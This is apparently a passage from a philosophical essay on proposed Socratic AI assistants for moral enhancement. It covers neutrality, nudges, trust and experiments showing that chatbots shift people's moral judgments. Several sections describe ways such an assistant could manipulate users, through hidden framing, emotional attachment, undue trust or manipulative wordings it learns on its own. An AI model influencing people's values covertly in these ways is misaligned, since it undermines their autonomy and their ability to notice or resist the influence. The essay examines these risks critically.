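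Volkman and Gabriels propose instead a set of AI mentors, each trained in one wisdom tradition. These might include a virtual Epictetus, a virtual Confucius, and even rival mentors from the same tradition. The mentors would argue with the user and potentially with each other, but the user would remain in charge. Developers could add one mentor at a time. Volkman and Gabriels thought the technology was nearly ready, citing a version of GPT-3 trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, whose output experts on Dennett often mistook for his own writing. Volkman and Gabriels accept that so many perspectives could make moral improvement harder, but they see making it harder as a philosopher's proper job.

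A Confucian mentor might tell the daughter that leaving her mother to paid strangers falls short of what a child owes a parent. A Stoic one might ask how much of her distress is about things she can't control. SocrAI could describe both views, but the mentors would defend them against her objections, so she would probably have to think harder.

Lara's defense of neutrality, published two years earlier, answers part of this criticism. SocrAI would be neutral only about substantive values, meaning views about what is right or good. It would be firmly committed to procedural values such as consistency, clarity and respect for facts, which Lara thinks would rule out many widely held moral positions. Several irreconcilable positions could still meet these standards, and SocrAI should show the user as many of them as possible, although nobody would be arguing for them.

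Lara favors neutrality mainly because users' values aren't really their own if a designer's values heavily directed the conversation. Committed mentors do seem to carry this risk. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used one model built on utilitarian principles and another built on deontological principles, which put duties first, and found that such models can change people's moral inclinations. Having several mentors protects users only if they listen to more than one, and a daughter who already felt guilty might consult only the Confucian.

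The appeal to the real Socrates also works against Volkman and Gabriels' proposal. They call Socrates a flesh-and-blood agent, which a virtual Epictetus isn't, and they describe their mentors as tools, more like interactive books than people. John Stuart Mill thought we should hear opinions from people who actually believe them, and a language model playing a Stoic may not believe anything.

But Lara's defense doesn't show that SocrAI would be neutral, even about substantive values. In the 2020 paper, Lara and Deckers say that a user's judgments should cohere under one ultimate criterion. Someone who appeals to general happiness in one case and to respect for persons in another would have to find a higher principle that reconciles the two. Some philosophers, such as W. D. Ross, think there are several basic duties and no master principle, so the assistant would treat their considered view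 as a defect. Lara also says that morality formally requires equal consideration of everyone's interests, which many people who put their families first would dispute.

The plausibility check favors the status quo because it prompts people to reconsider when they depart from common sense. In a slave-owning society, it would have warned abolitionists but not slave owners.

A language model's answers would also reflect values other than those in its designers' rules, because a model trained on human writing learns opinions as well as grammar. GPT-3's abilities come from pre-training on a large body of text. It often didn't need further training for each task, but Lara was wrong to write that it didn't need pre-training.

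Even an assistant with no opinions would have to choose its questions. As Rossi points out, deciding which assumption to challenge and when to stop can shape where a conversation goes. The assistant asked the daughter why her mother couldn't take risks if her brother could. It could have asked why her brother should take risks that might leave his family grieving. Either question tests her consistency, but the second might have led her to disapprove of her brother's climbing and still favor the care home for her mother.

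A more realistic aim would be for the assistant to question opposite conclusions equally hard. Developers could test this by running the same conversation twice, starting once with "care home" and once with "stay at home", and comparing the assistant's questions. Volkman and Gabriels' system would need a similar test, because somebody has to decide which mentors to build and which one speaks first.

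### Which influences are allowed

Lara and Rodríguez-López ask whether SocrAI may also use nudges. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably influences people without forbidding options or changing incentives much. They distinguish three kinds:

| Kind of nudge | How it works | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering | Uses a mental shortcut to steer a choice | Putting fruit where cafeteria customers will see it first |
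| Blocking | Uses an automatic reaction to make people pay attention | A sticker of a fly in a urinal |
| Informing | Gives facts, reminders or time to think | A cooling-off period before a decision |

A common objection to nudges is that they bypass reflection. Lara and Rodríguez-López reply that someone who always takes the nearest food is just as autonomous whether fruit is nearest by chance or by design. They think manipulation is the real danger, and they test for it by asking whether the nudge serves criteria other than the person's own, whether the person can see what it is doing, and whether the person can easily resist it.

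Lara and Deckers reject a proposal for companion robots that smile when children share toys, because it imposes the designers' idea of justice. They think SocrAI avoids this because it only promotes good reasoning, but that depends on SocrAI being neutral, which its critics dispute.

The second test is transparency. An attentive person should be able to work out a nudge's purpose without much effort, even if it isn't obvious at once. It isn't enough for an institution to announce what it is doing. A government could openly say that it was using subliminal advertising to promote toothbrushing, but citizens couldn't check whether it was using the technique for anything else.

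The nudges Lara and Deckers recommend for SocrAI mostly inform or block. They are meant to counter biases such as clinging to familiar ideas, holding a view more firmly when faced with contrary evidence, and following the majority. The assistant might stress how reliable a source is, remind users that they used to say something different, or show a red light when users are too tired to decide. It would have to be careful with the plausibility check, because telling people that their view is unusual could encourage them to follow the majority.

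Lara and Rodríguez-López reject questions worded to push users toward doubt without their noticing, even though SocrAI is supposed to encourage doubt. Suppose the assistant asks the daughter "What else have you overlooked?" instead of "Is there anything else?" The first version assumes that she has overlooked something. She will probably notice this only after she has answered, if at all. Lara and Rodríguez-López compare such framing to road markings that make drivers feel they are going faster, so that they brake before they understand why. A user who can't see the influence in time can't object to it or question whether it serves neutrality.

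Their concern is reasonable, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that even a short conversation can have lasting effects on people's moral values. But the rule against hidden framing is difficult to apply, because any wording frames a question somehow. A system that learns from experience could also find manipulative wordings that nobody designed. In Lara's 2021 example, SocrAI learns to let an inaccuracy pass for the time being, which is uncomfortably close to a tactic the user can recognize only afterward.

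They also suggest nudges to motivate users, since people often fail to do what they have decided is right. If the daughter kept putting off calling the care agency, SocrAI could remind her that she had promised to do it this week. It could emphasize that the decision was her own, tell her how much her reasoning had improved, or say that she was doing better than other users, but only when this was true. These nudges are fairly easy to recognize, but some people find it much harder than others to resist praise or the wish to appear consistent. Lara and Rodríguez-López therefore want a study of the user's psychology before SocrAI uses these nudges.

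They rule out motivating people through emotional attachment. In 2020, Lara and Deckers suggested that users would trust an assistant more if its personality resembled theirs. By 2021, Lara had rejected this because it could make users dependent or easier to manipulate. He wanted an assistant without any human or animal form. The later paper keeps that restriction and applies similar reasoning to virtual reality. SocrAI may use it to show the daughter what a resident's day is like, but not to make her feel so much pity that she can hardly choose anything else.

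## Whether its users become morally better

The daughter changed her plan twice during her conversation with the assistant. To call this moral enhancement, we need reason to think that her last plan was better than her first, or that she has become better at making such plans. A neutral assistant can't show either just by comparing her plan with the right one.

### Better by what standard

*Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016) describes John, a white American who grew up among racists. John sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it. Klincewicz then imagines giving John the advisor that Savulescu and Maslen proposed, which bases its advice on the user's own ranking of values. John gives justice and benevolence the maximum weight, so the advisor tells him to report the officer. He still doesn't, because in his eyes Chinese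 people "just do not count in certain situations". Klincewicz expects people with such an advisor to keep acting as they did before.

Klincewicz wrote before the Socratic assistant was proposed. Such an assistant would at least ask John why Chinese people don't count. He would have to name a difference that justifies ignoring the abuse, and the assistant could check whether the difference was real. But if John made an exception for a Chinese neighbor he likes, the assistant would point out the inconsistency, and he could remove it either by reporting the officer or by turning against his neighbor, since consistency alone doesn't determine which he should do.

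In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) note that such an assistant might bring people's decisions into line with their own values, or it might make those decisions morally better. Helping people follow their own values may also improve their decisions morally if those values are roughly right, but it could make someone with badly misguided values worse.

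Lara considers a related worry, that an assistant with no substantive values would train sophists, people who can argue well for any conclusion. He replies that SocrAI's procedural standards already exclude many moral positions. This seems right about most racism, which usually depends on false claims or on exceptions that people can't justify. The reply is less convincing about a coherent and well-informed egoist.

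Suppose the daughter's brother uses the assistant too. He wants their mother to live wherever will leave him the largest inheritance. He knows what each arrangement costs, and he is consistent: he thinks everyone should look after themselves, and he wouldn't blame his sister for doing so. The assistant tells him that most people would disapprove, which he already knew. It lets him experience a day as a care-home resident, and he learns from this what to say to his mother to get his way. He has met the standards of fact, clarity and logic, and the assistant has made him better at pursuing his own interests.

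Lara and Deckers seem to accept that logic can't refute the brother. In their argument against moral machines, they give the question of whether to follow an egoist's logical conclusions as an example of a synthetic judgment, which logic alone can't settle. Lara could instead appeal to his claim that morality formally requires equal consideration of everyone's interests. That claim would rule out the brother's position at once, but only because it is a substantive value about whose interests matter. Lara would do better to admit that the assistant has this one commitment. The assistant would be a little less neutral, but it could object to the brother's view.

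### From a good argument to a good act

Even if the daughter's final plan is better, she still has to carry it out. Lara and Deckers admit that their assistant can directly correct only cognitive limitations, and that strong emotions or a weak will may keep people from acting on a sound judgment. They hope it will affect motivation indirectly. A good argument can lead people to rethink their emotional attitudes, and virtual reality can make them take the consequences of their actions more seriously. People may also feel prouder of a decision because it is their own.

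Lara later adds that people are more motivated by a conclusion they have worked for, especially by debating with an expert. He calls this a plausible assumption, and it is, but people can take pride in reasoning that leads to a wrong conclusion, as the brother could. Someone who has spent an hour defending a plan may also be less willing to reconsider it when the facts change.

By Landes and colleagues' definition, moral enhancement has to improve people's motives, so that they do what they ought to do for its own sake. Someone who behaves well to earn a reward, or out of deference to a machine, does not count as morally enhanced.

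They therefore apply their distinction between deference and inspiration to machines. Authority machines give moral advice for users to follow, and inspiration machines help users see the reasons for themselves. If you tell a friend that it is raining, what your friend knows depends on how reliable you are, but if you point out of the window, it doesn't. Landes and colleagues, like Richter, stress that deferring doesn't give people moral understanding. They add that people who always defer leave it to others to question their community's moral views.

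Asking questions isn't enough to make a machine inspiring. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can really be an instruction, and an assertion can inspire if the user treats it as something to think about. The user's attitude matters most, and it is hard for a designer to control. In another version of the story about the biologist, she just laughs when the joking colleague asks whether she ran the right tests, but she has good reason to check when a colleague trained in statistics asks the same question. Users must likewise find the assistant worth hearing, but if they come to see it as a moral authority, they may stop thinking for themselves.

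Landes and colleagues conclude that the Socratic assistant is one of the most promising designs. They make a good case that it would improve understanding, but their definition requires better motives. They say it would improve motives indirectly, by making users more sensitive and more critical of their own positions. Lara and Deckers also needed this step from better understanding to better motives, and it is the doubtful part of the argument. James, the biased judge, is still biased even though he already understands what is wrong with his bias.

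### How much trust is too much

In 2020, Lara and Deckers wanted users to trust the assistant more than a human partner. They thought this was possible because people judge machines largely by their past performance and know that human advisers have lapses of logic and will. To increase trust further, they suggested giving the assistant a personality like the user's and showing up-to-date statistics of its successes.

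Lara dropped both suggestions in 2021 and relied instead on letting users ask about the assistant's sources. This was an improvement, partly because it isn't clear what a success rate would measure. A medical program's success rate can be based on correct diagnoses, but one based on how many users changed their minds would measure a moral assistant's persuasiveness.

Lara still expects users to trust the assistant more than a human teacher, and that trust could bring deference back. Lara and Deckers end their 2020 paper by saying that with such a reliable partner, "resisting the force of reason will be much more difficult". The same trust would also make it more difficult to resist the assistant itself. Klincewicz welcomes this effect in his own proposal, a system that would argue from theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism. He thinks it could persuade people whom other people can't,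 because they put "sometimes undue trust" in automated technology. A user who accepts an argument out of undue trust is deferring, even if the argument is good.

Whether users become morally better depends on what they trust the assistant about. If the daughter accepts its figures on how often care-home residents fall, she is relying on it for a fact, as we all rely on others for facts, and Lara's explanations of sources would help her check. But if the assistant tells her that two of her beliefs contradict each other, and she gives one up without seeing the contradiction, she has deferred to it about her own reasoning and has no source to check. As a simple safeguard, the assistant could ask her to explain the contradiction in her own words before she revises either belief.

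### Compared with a human teacher

Lara asks why anyone would need a machine if a human teacher could use the same method. He imagines an ideal teacher with training in philosophy, access to the same databases and a commitment to neutrality, and compares this teacher with the machine on skill, neutrality and motivation.

Lara thought SocrAI would be more skilled than a human teacher at processing information and at noticing when a user was too tired to decide. He thought the human would be better at conversation, though language models have mostly removed that advantage. He also counted availability as part of skill. He expected SocrAI to be expensive at first and then to get cheaper, perhaps with public subsidies. Unlike a human teacher, it would be available at any hour, and it would work in more languages than most teachers know.

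Lara thinks the machine would be more neutral than a human teacher because it lacks the emotional biases that humans evolved. This argument is less convincing if SocrAI runs on a language model, which would carry human biases. He also thinks an unemotional assistant may suit people who are too shy, irritable or violent to work well with a teacher. He expects the machine to motivate people better too, because they would find it more reliable and predictable, and because virtual reality would show them other people's perspectives more vividly.

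The best of these arguments is that the assistant would be widely available. Hardly anyone has an ideal Socratic teacher, and the daughter was still working on her decision at one in the morning. For most people, the realistic alternative is a friend, a book or nobody. But people may not keep using the assistant just because it is available. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, finds it hard to see Socratic systems as anything other than advanced tools for moral education. She expects them to be slow and many users to lack the persistence they require, and she thinks they might leave people without a clear answer to a difficult dilemma. She rates them well on autonomy and moral skills but calls their effectiveness "questionable". Her assessment is awkward for Lara and Deckers, who turned to technology partly because they saw the same faults in traditional methods.

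### Effort and side effects

If the assistant did work, its users might deserve less credit for improving. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) examines this objection, which critics of enhancement usually make about sport and study drugs. It describes two women, Alison and Beth, who are both quick to anger, hold grudges and cheat on their taxes. Alison spends years working on her character, while Beth takes a pill that instantly gives her exactly the same beliefs, attitudes and dispositions as Alison. Many people would think Beth's improvement was worth less, because the value of an achievement depends on substantial effort and ability.

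Gordon and colleagues accept that this objection probably applies to Beth's pill, which improves her without any effort on her part. They argue that it is much weaker against technologies that only help people make their own efforts. They include Socratic AI among these, provided it works roughly as its designers say, because its users can't improve without thinking. They add that a lesser achievement may still be worth having, since other people may be suffering from Alison's behavior while she slowly improves herself.

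This seems true of the assistant as Lara and Deckers describe it. But in practice, a lazy user could paste its questions into another chatbot and copy the answers, so the designers can't guarantee that users will make the effort they ask for.

O'Neill and colleagues are more worried about what else such systems might do. They mostly discuss assistants that know a user's values and help with purchases and other everyday choices, but several of their concerns also apply to a Socratic assistant:

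- Privacy: a detailed record of someone's moral views would interest employers, landlords, divorce lawyers and blackmailers. The daughter's conversation includes doubts about her duty to her mother that she might not want her brother to read.
- Outside influence: designers' values affect any system in ways that users can't fully detect, so users may not notice if it is changing their own values.
- Missing reasons: people may act on advice that neither they nor the system can justify. This is a smaller problem for an assistant that makes users give reasons.
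- Lower standards: people who constantly hear that they fall short of their principles may adopt easier principles.
- Isolation: people may discuss moral questions less with one another, and personalized systems could increase polarization.

The fourth risk is particularly relevant to Socratic questioning, because exposing inconsistencies is one of its main methods. Someone who believes in giving generously to charity but rarely does so can become consistent by giving more or by weakening the belief, which is easier. Isolation matters in the care-home case because the daughter's plan affects her mother and brother. An hour with the assistant could prepare her to talk to them, or it could leave her feeling that she had already settled the question.

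### Experiments on users

Most of the relevant experiments test persuasion. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's moral advice had a surprisingly strong influence on people's judgments about the "bridge" dilemma, which asks whether to push a stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save five other people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an online experiment from May 2023 that used the same dilemma. The researchers altered ChatGPT's answers to test whether its influence came from its arguments, and found that its advice affected people's judgments even without a justification. ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

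That result is evidence against the view that people respond mainly to how strong an argument is. A Socratic assistant gives no verdict, which should help, but users could treat its plausibility check as one.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* describes a longer test. In the first of its two experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with either a deontological or a utilitarian chatbot, both of which the researchers had built on GPT-4o. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas again without help. The researchers measured deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately, so one could rise without the other falling.

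Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it was built on and left the other roughly unchanged. The table shows how far apart the two groups were, in standard deviations:

| Inclination | Right after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological (higher with the deontological chatbot) | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian (higher with the utilitarian chatbot) | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large effects, though the first gap shrank by about two-fifths in two weeks. In the second experiment, the shifts carried over to people's opinions of social and political policies. The researchers take the lasting change as a sign that people had internalized the arguments, but the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so people could instead have remembered their earlier decisions. If they had gained understanding, they should also have done better on dilemmas they had never discussed.

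*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports a smaller study, with 53 participants, 47 of whom took part in the follow-up. People rated how immoral something was, and a chatbot then argued for a more lenient view if their rating was above the midpoint of the scale, or a stricter one if it was below. Extreme ratings tend to drift back toward the middle anyway, so the comparison with a chatbot that discussed non-moral topics is important. This experiment, like the other two, shows that chatbots can change moral judgments, but none of the three tests whether the new judgments are better. The chatbot in this study was clearly not designed to lead people toward the truth, since each person's initial rating determined which way it argued.

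Research on Socratic chatbots has concentrated on critical thinking and other academic skills. In *An LLM-based educational chatbot to promote Critical Thinking*, Favero Montero reports that the Maike project's Socratic tutors outperformed two non-Socratic ones on every measure, but another language model simulated the learners. Real students used the SocraticAI tutor, but they were learning to program.

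The study that came closest to testing moral reasoning used virtual reality and no Socratic dialogue. Gordon and colleagues describe this 2024 study by Dunivan and colleagues, in which people watched either an immersive film about refugee children or a control film. The refugee film didn't measurably increase empathy or compassion, but it shifted people's moral reasoning away from personal interest and toward general principles. This is encouraging for the part of SocrAI that would show users other people's lives. The film also increased the importance people gave to care and harm. Lara wants virtual reality to improve understanding without promoting any particular value, which this result suggests may be difficult.

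There is even less evidence about loss of skill. Landes and colleagues cite research linking habitual GPS use to worse spatial memory, but also a study in which professional Go players improved after observing how AI programs played. This may be because drivers can follow directions without thinking about the route, while Go players still have to choose every move. If so, a Socratic assistant would be less likely to erode skill than one that gives advice. But moral reasoning may not work like navigation or Go, and no known experiment has tested the loss of moral skill.

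No trial has tested the Socratic assistant's central claim, that being questioned by a machine makes people better at moral reasoning. A useful trial would randomly assign people to a Socratic assistant, a chatbot that gives advice, or no help. Some weeks later, everyone would face new dilemmas without assistance, and judges who didn't know which group each person had been in would rate their reasons. The researchers would also need to check whether participants had done what they decided to do, since better arguments might not change their behavior. And they would have to agree in advance on how to score someone whose reasons are clear, consistent and entirely selfish.
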